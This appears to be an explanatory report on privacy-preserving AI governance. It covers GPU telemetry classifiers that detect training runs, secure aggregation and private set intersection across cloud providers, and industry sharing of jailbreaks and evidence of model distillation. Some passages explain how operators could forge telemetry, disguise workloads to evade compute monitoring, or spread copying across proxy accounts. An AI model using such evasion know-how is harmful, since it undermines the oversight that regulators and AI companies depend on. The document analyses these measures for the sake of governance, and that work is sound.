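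Their classifier correctly classified 98.2 per cent of the 30-second windows of readings. It detected 98.9 per cent of the windows from AI training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others. When they tested it on a chip model missing from its training data, it was still more than 99 per cent accurate. But no run used more than eight chips, whereas the largest training runs use tens of thousands. The tests also didn't include a chatbot serving many users at once.

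The sensor readings pass through software that the machine's operator controls. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, warn that someone with full control of the computer can forge or suppress the readings. Rahman and Tajdari's result therefore depends on separate proof that the readings are unaltered.

An inspector's own sensor, clamped around the chip's power cable, avoids this dependence but requires physical access to the machine. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used one to measure the current flowing into a single H200, a newer NVIDIA chip. They collected 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, taking about 10 million measurements a second. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work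 with 97 per cent accuracy, including for language models that weren't in its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 55 per cent of the time.

The inference recordings covered only the stage when the model reads prompts. A chatbot also generates text, which loads the chip differently, so the 97 per cent figure may not hold for ordinary chatbot traffic.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also measured the current flowing into one H200, but used it to check whether the chip was running the workload its operator had declared. The inspector first records the current while the chip runs that workload, and software then raises an alarm whenever the current stops resembling the recordings. The method needs no examples of training because it checks only for departures from the declared workload.

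On the test day, Kimpson hid short episodes of training among declared inference. The check found all 188 scored episodes, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. The check raised no false alarms during those 28 minutes of inference, but with so little data, the true rate during inference could be as high as six an hour.

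An alarm in this scheme indicates undeclared work, which may or may not be training. When the chip did undeclared non-AI work, the alarm was on 99.8 per cent of the time. This is the correct result if the operator has promised to declare everything, but it would make the scheme unworkable for a provider whose customers change their jobs every hour.

The recordings must also be thorough. When Kimpson left the chip's idle time out of them, the alarm was on for nearly all of that time. With recordings from a single day, the alarm also flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of inference on other days.

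Detection falls for some workloads that an operator has deliberately disguised, in the worst cases to below half.

### How many flags are right

About 97 per cent of the windows that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flagged as training were training, but more than half of their runs were training. In a data centre where training is rare, most of the classifier's flags would be false.

Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 windows, or 1 per cent, are training. The classifier flags 99 of them, but it also flags 303 of the other 9,900 (3.06 per cent). Only 99 of the 402 flags, or about 25 per cent, are correct.

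| Share of windows that are training | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

If 1 per cent of windows are training, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 3.06 to about 0.11 per cent, with no loss of detection, for nine out of ten flags to be right. Heim and colleagues had already warned that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high because of the possible consequences when a provider wrongly reports a customer to a regulator.

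The number of flags is another problem. At a rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 20,000 chips would produce about 54,000 a day. That rate is based on a single alarm, so the true number could be much higher or lower.

A provider could require several flagged windows in a row before acting. This would filter out brief errors but not a job that is consistently misclassified. If errors were independent, the chance of three false flags in a row would be about 1 in 35,000. They probably aren't independent, because a job that resembles training for 30 seconds is likely to resemble it for hours.

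Choosing carefully whom to check helps more. If a provider first uses billing data to exclude every customer too small to matter, large training runs will be much more common among the few that remain. Most of those customers will say openly that they are training. The classifier is then needed for those who claim to be doing only inference, and the share of them who are secretly training could again be 1 per cent or less. In this group, a flag is enough reason to question a customer, but not to cut off their service.

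### Is this telemetry privacy-preserving?

Rahman and Tajdari call their readings "privacy-preserving" because they contain no model parameters, training data or code. The description is largely right for conversations. Temperature and power readings taken once a second on a chip that serves many users should reveal very little about what any one of them typed.

But readings without content can still expose people. Parshall describes how Sacramento's electricity utility identified customers with an average load above 3.8 kilowatts and gave lists of them to the police for inspection. The meter readings showed only how much power these households used, not what anyone was doing at home, but high use was enough to draw police attention.

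For an AI company, the greater danger is to its trade secrets. Heim and colleagues concede in a footnote that analysing some kinds of metadata "could risk exposing details of the customer's data". Monfared and colleagues say that monitoring must not leak a model's architecture (how its parts are arranged), its training data or the logic of the application.

Memory use can reveal an upper limit on a model's size, which many companies keep secret. Suppose that eight chips run one copy of a company's newest model, and each reports 70 gigabytes in use. Together they hold 560 gigabytes, so if each parameter takes two bytes, the model has at most 280 billion parameters. The real number is lower because memory also holds the conversations in progress, but a rival would still learn something useful from the limit.

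Timing can be just as revealing. Kimpson and colleagues explain in their study of data-centre power that the length of the training cycle depends on the model's size, the amount of data in each step and how the company divides the work among its chips. A competitor may be able to infer when to expect a new product from the date a large training run stops. Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier learned to recognise the communication pattern of one method of splitting a model across chips. They present this as a strength, since it makes training harder to hide, but it also means the readings contain information about a company's engineering.

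Attackers with better equipment have learned more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite researchers who recovered the architecture and parameters of neural networks from physical signals, and others who reconstructed users' text from how a model divided its work among its specialised parts. In their paper on covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues cite work that recovered architectures from a chip's magnetic field and memory traffic, as well as attacks that used power and energy counters which ordinary software can read. These counters resemble some of Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings, so the danger isn't limited to attackers with a probe beside the machine.

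None of this shows that an outsider could reconstruct a model from nine readings a second. Rahman and Tajdari didn't test what else their readings reveal, and Gargiulo and Kulp didn't test this for their recordings, nor did Kimpson. Until someone tests this, "content-free" would describe such telemetry more accurately than "privacy-preserving".

The risk also depends on who receives the data. The cloud provider already has billing and cluster data, so using them for one more purpose reveals little new, unless the provider also develops AI models and competes with its customer. Passing second-by-second readings to a regulator creates another copy that someone could steal or demand in court. A foreign inspector's probe is even more sensitive, because it would give another government a very detailed record of a company's most valuable work.

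### How coarse the readings can be

Less frequent readings should reveal fewer secrets, but they may no longer distinguish training from inference. The lowest sampling rate that can still distinguish them depends on where the sensor is.

| Record | Interval tested | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Current into one chip | About 38,000 readings a second or more | Training, inference or non-AI work |
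| Power of a whole data centre | At least two readings a second | Whether a large training run is under way, in simulations |
| A chip's own nine readings | One of each per second | Whether the chip is training a model |
| Electricity meter | 15 minutes to an hour | A possible undeclared computing site |
| Bill | Hours of rental | The most computing a customer could have done |

When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their sampling rate by a factor of 256, accuracy fell only from 96.6 to 94.6 per cent. One rate in between gave 92.1 per cent, so a difference of a few points may be partly chance. But even their slowest rate was about 38,000 measurements a second, which is far too detailed to count as coarse.

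A meter for a whole data centre can be much slower. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, two readings a second were enough, as long as each was an average over half a second or less. Their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute recording, or about three false alarms a day for each data centre. They had no measurements from a real data centre, and other machinery with a regular cycle could also set off the alarm.

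This method fails at one reading a second. If the training cycle also lasts about a second, each reading falls at nearly the same point in the cycle, and the swing in power almost disappears from the record. The classifier can work at that rate with the chip's own sensors because it combines nine kinds of reading and also uses slower changes, such as the way memory fills up.

Rahman and Tajdari shortened their windows from 30 seconds to 5 and lost less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. The classifier can therefore work from a few seconds of data, but every window still contained one set of readings a second, so the result does not show whether coarser data would be enough. They list slower sampling as future work. The study provides no evidence that the classifier would still work if a provider stored only one average a minute to protect its customers.

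Hourly electricity data can't show whether chips are training a model, but they may help find undeclared computers. Parshall considers a site with 16 H100s, the largest group that a proposed treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, the site would draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 average American households. Most businesses use far less power at night, so a steady load stands out.

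It is uncertain how clearly the steady load of AI training stands out from the loads of other buildings. Parshall looked for similarly steady loads in two sets of buildings, one measured and one simulated in a national computer model. The buildings in both sets average at least 50 kilowatts, about twice the load of the 16-chip site. Six of the 796 measured buildings had such a load, compared with about 8 of the 492,000 simulated ones. If the measured proportion held for the whole country, inspectors would have about 3,700 false alarms to check instead of about 8.

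Like the hospital with its approval times, a cloud provider can take detailed readings and share only a coarse result. It could run the classifier on second-by-second readings inside its own data centre. For the customer with 20,000 chips, it might report only that the customer declared inference, that the rental allowed at most 1.6 × 10^26 operations at 16-bit speed, and that the classifier flagged 2 per cent of the week's windows. The regulator would receive no memory figures or exact times. It would have to trust that the readings were genuine and that the provider had run the agreed program, unless an auditor could check both.

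Deleting the readings afterwards would protect the customer, but a provider that kept only the weekly percentages could not correct its earlier reports if it later learned that the classifier had mistaken a new training method for inference. Heim and colleagues expect the patterns that distinguish training to change as companies adopt new algorithms and chips, which could cause such mistakes.

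## Adding up figures from several organisations without pooling them

Each cloud provider sees only its own bills, but a customer can rent from several providers at once. Suppose an AI company trains a model with 4 × 10^24 operations at provider A, 3 × 10^24 at B and 5 × 10^24 at C. Each figure is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the total is 1.2 × 10^25, and none of the three providers can tell that the ​threshold has been crossed. The split could be deliberate, since, as Ansari points out, a customer turned away by one provider can divide its work among others.

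If the providers sent one another their figures, each would reveal to its competitors how much business it does. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that reveals a total without revealing each party's figure. Suppose three providers' figures are 4, 3 and 5, in units of 10^24 operations, and a regulator wants to know whether the total is above 10.

### Masks that cancel

Each pair of providers privately agrees on a random number, called a mask. One provider adds the mask to its figure and the other subtracts it. For example, A and B might choose 17, A and C might choose 8, and B and C might choose 21.

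| Provider | Own figure | Masks | Number sent to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 17 + 8 | 29 |
| B | 3 | − 17 + 21 | 7 |
| C | 5 | − 8 − 21 | −24 |

The regulator adds 29, 7 and −24 and gets 12. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel and 12 is the sum of the real figures.

Masks as small as these would reveal something about the figures. A's 29, for example, shows that its figure is at most 29. Real systems therefore make the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. With a limit of 1,000 and masks drawn evenly at random from 0 to 999, C would send 976 instead of −24, and the total of 1,012 would wrap around to 12. Each number the regulator receives is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999, whatever the original figure was. The limit only has to be higher than any possible total.

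### Dropouts, lies and collusion

If C's connection fails before it sends its number, the regulator has only 29 + 7 = 36. This total is meaningless because it still includes the masks that C's number would have cancelled. A and B can repair it by revealing the masks they share with C, 8 and 21. The regulator subtracts these from 36 and gets 7, the correct sum for A and B.

In a large group, more participants may drop out during the repair. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) presents a protocol for phones, which often lose their connections. Each phone splits its secrets into pieces beforehand and distributes them among the others. Any large enough group of phones can rebuild a secret from its pieces, but a smaller group learns nothing about it. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical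 EEG Data* (2026) uses the same kind of recovery for a model trained on recordings of brain activity.

The repair can expose C's figure. If C's −24 was only late, the regulator can use the masks it now has to work out that −24 + 8 + 21 = 5. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this by having each participant add an extra mask that it chooses alone. If C's extra mask is 13, C sends −11 instead. The regulator can ask the others for C's shared masks if C dropped out, or for C's extra mask if it didn't, but honest participants never reveal both. When the late −11 arrives, removing the shared masks gives 18, which still hides the 5.

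This is secure only if more than half of the participants finish, even when the server that adds the figures follows the rules. The proportion rises to two-thirds if the server might lie about who dropped out, and to four-fifths if it can also read some participants' memory. With only three providers, the four-fifths threshold requires all three to finish.

A missing provider can reverse the regulator's conclusion, whereas a missing phone hardly affects a survey of thousands. The repaired total of 7 is below the threshold, so the regulator would wrongly clear the customer. If the regulator published the total, A could also subtract its own 4 and learn B's exact figure. With so few contributors, the regulator should cancel the calculation and start again.

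Masks hide false figures as well as honest ones. If C wants to protect a valued customer, it can report 1 instead of 5. It then sends −28, the total falls to 8, and no one can tell from the three numbers that anyone lied.

Contributors can also collude. B and C can work out A's figure by subtracting their own 3 and 5 from the total of 12. Cryptography can't prevent this, because the total itself makes it possible. There is also a trade-off between tolerating colluders and tolerating dropouts. *LightSecAgg* (2021) states that, in the masking protocol it tries to improve on, the number of participants minus the number of dropouts must be greater than the number of colluders. Three providers can therefore cope with one dropout and one colluder, but not with one dropout and two colluders.

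### Finding the same customer on different lists

Before adding their figures, the providers must confirm that the figures are for the same customer. A might list the customer as "Northlight AI" and B as "Northlight Research Ltd", while C might have only the name of a reseller. Exchanging customer lists would settle some of these cases but also reveal every other customer.

Private set intersection finds the entries that two lists have in common without revealing the rest. In one simple version, A scrambles each customer's company registration number with a secret key and sends the results to B, which scrambles them again with its own key. B's list goes through the same steps in the opposite order. The order doesn't affect the result, so a number on both lists ends up as the same code, and neither provider can unscramble the codes that don't match. According to *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI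 via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (2026), private set intersection is already used to find which of a person's contacts use an app and to check passwords against lists of stolen ones.

Some versions of private set intersection also add up figures. *PrivacyGo* (2025) describes one called private intersection-sum, in which each entry on one list has a number attached and the parties learn only the total for the entries that match. Ordinary private set intersection reveals the matches themselves, which can be sensitive. For example, if A learns that a customer also rents from B, it knows to undercut B's price for that customer.

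*Labeled Delegated PSI and its Applications in the Public Sector* (Verslype, Kerschbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a separate collector records only for people who appear in every contributor's database, with codes instead of names. The contributors learn nothing, not even how many people matched. The collector must not collude with any contributor. Verslype and colleagues worked with a government body that links citizens' tax and health data.

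In the computing example, requiring a match on every list would miss a customer that used 6 at A, 6 at B and nothing at C, even though its total is over the threshold. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) proposes a more suitable rule, which reveals an entry if it appears on at least a chosen number of lists. Cloud providers could set that number at two. The paper's setting is a Canadian programme that analyses the network logs of 106 research and education institutions for signs of attack. An internet address that contacts many of the institutions is suspicious, and other addresses can stay private.

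These methods work best when every provider records the same identifier for each customer. Verslype and colleagues note that approximate matching, such as on names or telephone numbers, takes far more computing and communication than exact matching. The simplest approach compares every entry on one list with every entry on the other, which means 10 billion comparisons for two lists of 100,000 customers. Newer protocols need fewer comparisons, but approximate matching still can't link two subsidiaries of the same company if their names are unrelated. Requiring providers to record who ultimately owns each large customer would probably help more than better cryptography.

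### The problem with few parties

Secure aggregation hides the figures while the parties add them up, but it doesn't limit what someone can work out from the total. In the terms of structured transparency, it gives input privacy without output privacy. If the regulator publishes the total of 12, A can subtract its own 4 and learn that B and C supplied 8 between them. With only two providers, each can work out the other's exact figure, so if A and B's total were 7, A would know that B supplied 3.

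The regulator can keep the total to itself, so that no provider can subtract its own figure from it. Or the system can release only whether the total crossed the threshold. If the answer is yes, A learns that B and C together supplied more than 6, but not that they supplied 8.

A yes-or-no answer can still reveal a lot when a figure is close to the threshold. If A supplied 9.9 and the answer is "no", the others supplied at most 0.1 between them. Repeated questions are also risky, because four well-chosen thresholds can identify any whole number from 0 to 15. A provider could get the same information by changing its own figure and rerunning the calculation until the answer changed. The parties should therefore fix the threshold and their figures beforehand and ask once per customer in each period.

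Simple masking can't produce this answer by itself, because whoever adds up the numbers sees the total. The providers would need a more general form of secure multi-party computation, a family of methods for calculating with data that no party can see in full. Jones and Geoghegan (2026), in *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here*, say the general form requires far too many computing resources for the volume of data that a popular app produces. Three providers with a few dozen very large customers would have much less to calculate.

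Financial firms guard their methods as trade secrets, which can hide dangers from regulators. Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011) therefore developed ways for firms to add up their risk exposures without a trusted third party. Lo later helped to build SCRAM, an MIT system that combines companies' losses from cyberattacks. Seven large companies contributed data on 50 security incidents to a trial, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. The companies had to use their own secret keys to unlock the combined result, and they unlocked no other data.

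Magrefty's 2024 MIT thesis, *Advancing SCRAM*, treated the published totals as a set of equations and showed that they reveal sensitive information about individual companies. SCRAM's developers had hoped for 70 or 80 participants. They told Help Net Security, in *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*, that a larger sample would make the size of a single incident less likely to leak. But many of the companies they approached wanted to see the first results before contributing, so the earliest participants had the least protection.

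### Federated analytics and Prio

With thousands of contributors, one who subtracts its own figure from the total learns almost nothing about any other. Federated analytics is designed for groups this large. Each device or organisation analyses its own data and sends only a result, which a central server combines with the others. *Mayfly* (Bian, Cheu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google system that uses this method to answer queries about groups of users from short-lived data on their devices, without storing the sensitive records centrally.

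Results can reveal private information even when the records behind them aren't sent. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word. Each phone sends a server a list of adjustments to the prediction model, and in common designs some of the adjustments for a word are non-zero only if the user typed it. A server that sees one phone's list can therefore tell which words its user typed. If secure aggregation first combines the lists from many phones, the server learns only that at least one person typed a given word.

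*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) uses a small set of servers instead of masks between contributors. Each contributor splits its figure into random-looking shares and sends one to each server. Suppose staff at one hospital refused to let its AI agent send 9 emails, staff at another refused 14, and the numbers wrap around at 1,000.

| | Real figure | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
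|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 9 | 412 | 597 |
| Second hospital | 14 | 805 | 209 |
| Total | 23 | 217 | 806 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes the total. The two totals, 217 and 806, make 1,023, which wraps around to 23. Neither server can learn anything about a hospital from the one share it receives. If a hospital fails to report, the others' figures can still be added up, because it has no masks in common with them.

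Prio also rejects impossible figures. In a simpler scheme, a malicious hospital could ruin the total by reporting minus 500 emails, and the servers couldn't detect it. In Prio, each contributor must prove that its figure is within an agreed range without revealing the figure. If the range is 0 to 1,023, the hospital can write its figure as ten binary digits and show that each digit *x* satisfies *x* × (*x* − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1.

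The hospital encodes these ten multiplications in three polynomials, *f*, *g* and *h*, where *h* should equal *f* × *g*, and gives each server shares of them. The servers test the equation at one random point. Two different polynomials of degree 20 can agree at no more than 20 points, so if the servers choose from billions of possible points, a false proof will almost certainly fail.

The proofs take fairly little work. With five servers around the world, Prio took 5.7 times as much work as collecting the data with no privacy protection, while a comparable system with conventional proofs took 267 times as much.

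But a valid figure may still be false. A hospital with 9 refused emails can report 2, and Prio will accept it. The total is also correct only if every server is honest, whereas contributors' figures stay private if just one is.

### The Distributed Aggregation Protocol

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, is standardising this approach. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules for contributors, two servers and the recipient of the result. It reached its twentieth draft in October 2026 and isn't final. A companion draft, *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), specifies the cryptography. It includes a newer version of Prio for sums, counts and histograms, and a method called Poplar for finding text that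 many people have in common, such as popular homepages.

Several of the protocol's rules prevent attacks by subtraction. The servers release a total only when it includes a minimum number of reports. They count each report only once, release each batch only once, and reject late reports. Under these rules, the maker of the hospital agent couldn't have reissued Tuesday's total with the departed customer left out.

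The minimum batch size doesn't help if most of the reports are fake. If a recipient submits 99 reports of its own to a batch with a minimum of 100, it can subtract them and read the only real one. A dishonest server could similarly expose a single contributor's data by filling a batch with that contributor's reports. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest having contributors prove who they are, which would be easy for hospitals or cloud providers but isn't practical for apps that people use without logging in.

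They also warn against running both servers on the same infrastructure. If both store unencrypted shares with one cloud company, that company can put the shares back together. In the computing example, the cloud companies are themselves the contributors, so if both servers ran on A's machines, A could read B's and C's figures.

### Systems in use

The largest deployments count events on phones and in web browsers. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a version of Prio measured how well Apple and Google's exposure notification apps were working. ISRG, a non-profit internet security group that helped to run it, has reported processing over 12 billion measurements. *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* (Geoghegan, 2022) describes how hard it was to coordinate the organisations. A full test required software from at least three of them, and they had no common release schedule. Faults were hard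 to trace because corrupted data was, by design, indistinguishable from valid data.

ISRG now runs Divvi Up, a service that uses the IETF's protocol. Its users include Firefox. Jones and Geoghegan, who work on Divvi Up, say it has processed over 4.5 billion reports in more than three years, with peaks above 450 million a week. They say the hardest obstacle was finding an independent organisation to run the second server, which Divvi Up offers to do.

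A pay survey in Boston is a closer model for oversight, because its contributors are employers. Each employer adds huge random numbers to its pay totals. It sends the disguised totals to Boston University and the random numbers to an independent third party, which gives the university only their sum. According to Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026), the 2025 round covered 125,000 employees at 101 organisations and found that women earned 88 cents for every dollar men earned.

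Those employers took part voluntarily, but Massachusetts has since passed a law that requires organisations with 100 or more employees to submit pay data. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* explains that the state chose the university to build the system. A government can therefore make reporting compulsory without receiving each company's figures. Boston University's *From Data to Policy* (2025) dates the project to 2014, about a decade before reporting became compulsory.

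### Trusted intermediaries and protected hardware

The older solution is to give every figure to one organisation that all the contributors trust. Verslype and colleagues describe how statistical offices in the US, France and Switzerland do this with citizens' data. Typically, a board approves a researcher's question, and the data holders send their records to the trusted organisation, which links them, removes the names and controls who sees the result. The organisation necessarily sees much more than the researcher does, and some of these organisations would like to hold less data.

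Trusted execution environments, the protected hardware that Google uses for its private usage summaries, can replace the intermediary. Contributors encrypt their figures so that only an approved program can read them.

| | Whom contributors must trust | Main cost | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted intermediary | One organisation, with every figure | Staff, security and legal agreements | A leak or court order exposes everyone's figures |
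| Masks between contributors | The others not to pool what they know | Every contributor has to stay connected | Dropouts stop the calculation or distort it |
| Two servers | At least one operator for privacy, both for a correct total | Finding an independent second operator | The operators collude, or one of them alters the total |
| Trusted execution environment | The chip's maker and whoever checked the program | Suitable hardware and outside review of the code | A flaw in the chip exposes every figure it processes |

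For three cloud providers and one question about each large customer, a trusted intermediary is probably the best choice. It can ask a provider for an invoice when a figure looks too low, recognise that two subsidiaries belong to one company, and tell the providers only "yes" or "no". Cryptography does none of this checking, but it is most useful where no single organisation is acceptable to everyone, for example because the providers are in rival countries, or where there are too many contributors for anyone to hold their data safely.

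### Noise that hides a whole organisation

None of these arrangements stops a reader from working backwards from an exact total. Adding noise through differential privacy does, but hiding a whole company takes far more noise than hiding one event. Suppose companies report how many incidents their AI systems caused in a year. At ε = 1, Laplace noise with a scale (average size) of 1 hides any single incident.

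That would protect a person involved in one incident, but not a company. Anyone who knew the figures of 19 companies out of 20 could subtract them from the total and get the last company's count almost exactly. To hide a company that may report up to 1,000 incidents, the noise needs a scale of 1,000.

| Number of companies, averaging 300 incidents each | Total | Average error, hiding one incident | Average error, hiding one company |
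|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,500 | 1 | 1,000 (67%) |
| 20 | 6,000 | 1 | 1,000 (17%) |
| 67 | 20,100 | 1 | 1,000 (5%) |

Lowering the cap reduces the noise but distorts the total. Suppose that nine companies have 100 incidents each and one has 1,000, for a total of 1,900. If the organisers cap each report at 200, the average error from noise falls from 1,000 to 200, but the total before noise falls to 1,100 because the cap removes 800 incidents from the company that an overseer would most want to know about.

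The size of the error also depends on who adds the noise. Prio itself adds none, and noise is optional in the IETF's protocol. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest that each of the two servers add its own, so that the guarantee holds even if one server is dishonest. This raises the average error from 1,000 to 1,500. If the companies trusted neither server and each added its own noise before reporting, the average error for 20 companies would be about 5,000 on a total of 6,000.

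Magrefty concluded that existing privacy methods are inadequate for groups as small as SCRAM's and proposed two others, both of which give up detail in return for privacy. One turns each number into yes-or-no questions, which companies answer with some randomness. The other puts similar values into groups and publishes summaries of the groups.

Noise would make the answer about the three cloud providers nearly worthless. If each provider might supply up to 10, hiding a provider at ε = 1 takes noise with a scale of 10. The true total of 12 is only 2 above the threshold, so the chance that noise pushes it below is

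½ × e^(−2/10) ≈ 0.41

The regulator would wrongly clear the customer about four times in ten. With so few contributors, it is better to give the regulator an exact yes-or-no answer and restrict who else receives it.

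## Information sharing between competing AI companies

Combined figures can show AI companies how large a problem is, but not how to stop it. A company that discovers a way round its model's safeguards has to reveal the method to warn rivals whose models may have the same weakness. If it catches a group of accounts copying its model, it can help rivals find the same people only by sharing details that identify them.

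### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six participants (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and three categories of information:

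- Vulnerabilities: flaws that make a model less safe or secure. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, which corrupts the material a model learns from.
- Threats: attempts to break into or manipulate a model, including who may be responsible, how they do it and what technical traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

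Only some of this information is operational metadata, such as the internet address behind an attack. A jailbreak is the text of the attack itself, so removing the text would leave nothing useful to share. Data minimisation therefore offers little protection here, and the agreement instead limits recipients to nine uses: detecting threats, monitoring for misuse, fixing their own vulnerabilities, improving safeguards, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, safety research, writing internal safety policies, and developing models more safely.

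These limits are hard to enforce. "Safe development" includes generating synthetic training data to close known safety gaps, so a company may train its model to refuse a rival's collection of jailbreaks. The same training may give the company a commercial advantage by making the model better at distinguishing chemistry students from people who want to poison someone. Limits on using information about capabilities are even harder to enforce, because staff who learn that a rival's unreleased model can find serious software flaws can't forget it when they plan their own next release. A company can reduce this problem by passing the information only to its safety and security teams, but outsiders can't easily check that it does.

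Little is public about the results. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes early trials in which the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) alerted researchers at other companies to jailbreaks that Anthropic had found. A later update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and hacking prompts that could serve good or bad ends. By May 2026 the Forum was reporting "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

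None of these documents gives the number of items shared or describes a specific fix. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found the details of implementation and use unclear. The Forum has since published the list of permitted uses, but this does not show what members have done.

Some secrecy makes sense, because publishing a jailbreak before every company has fixed it would help attackers. But the Forum could publish metadata about the exchange without that risk: how many jailbreaks members shared in a year, how many worked on another member's model, and how long a fix typically took. Outsiders would learn much more from those three numbers than from the present descriptions.

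### Detecting large-scale copying

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones and academics distil commercial models for research. The dispute is about competitors who distil a company's models in breach of its terms of service.

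Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities in this way. According to Toner, Anthropic traced over 16 million exchanges to them, through more than 24,000 accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which one developer testing an app could produce in a day. A limit on each account would therefore catch few of them, so the company has to detect that the accounts are connected. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that one proxy network, a service that hides where requests come from, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers.

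In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect such copying. It relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

Competing AI companies can find more of a copier's accounts if they share payment card details. Suppose a copier has 1,000 cards and uses each one to open one account at each of three companies. To each company, these accounts look like 1,000 separate customers. If one company catches 300 of them and shares the card details, the other two can each find 300 more just by matching the cards.

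It is uncertain how much copying matters. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress in June that US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that copying had helped cut the lead to between 4 and 6 months. Toner thinks copying gives Chinese developers some benefit but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. Copying can't reproduce a whole model, and she stresses that Chinese researchers are themselves inventive.

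### The signals, and whose data they are

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that the company identified the three developers from internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The US National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency recommend comparing account, payment, network and request data to find activity spread over many accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

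| Signal | What it can show | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Email address or phone number | One person opened many accounts | An IT department set up its staff |
| Payment card | Supposedly separate customers share a payer | One firm pays for several teams |
| Internet address | Many accounts use one network | A university, an office or a privacy service |
| Times and volume of requests | A program is running day and night | A customer's overnight job |
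| Repeated prompts | Someone is harvesting answers systematically | A researcher is testing the model |

The last signal isn't strictly metadata. Anthropic writes that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts revealed the copying. A program can measure volume without reading the prompts, but it has to read them to determine their focus.

Companies can try to compare prompts without revealing them by sharing hashes, or fingerprints, of the text. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Just Security, 2026) quotes the think tank CNAS, which includes "hashed prompts" in its list of useful signals. If two companies received the same prompt, their hashes will match. With an ordinary hash, though, changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint, so a copier can avoid a match by varying the wording slightly. Hashing also doesn't hide a prompt that someone can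 guess, just as it doesn't hide a guessable email address.

The first three signals are usually personal data when they concern an individual, and the others become personal data when a company attaches them to that person's account. Replacing names with codes helps less here than in a report to a regulator, because the recipient is supposed to find the matching customer. A signal is useful only if it matches a customer, and it is then personal data if that customer is a person. Secure matching can at most hide the entries that don't match.

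The Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice* says that most of what members share is technical, but that it can include online identifiers, information about prompts and answers, and timestamps connected with suspected misuse. Recipients may use personal data only for AI safety and security. People can ask the Forum to show, correct or delete their data, although it reserves the right to refuse some requests. This right is of limited use to someone who doesn't know a company shared their data. The notice sets no fixed deletion date.

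### Antitrust limits

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition. Exchanging information can be part of such an agreement, since companies that know each other's prices, costs or sales can more easily avoid undercutting one another.

Just Security quotes Meserole's testimony that the Forum's members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify copying. According to the testimony, they had not discussed how to counter it at all. He testified two months after the news that three of them were sharing information. Both accounts can be true if the companies were exchanging clues about copying but not agreeing on a response. Agreeing on one could create legal risk, because three competitors who jointly decide to refuse a customer may be organising a boycott.

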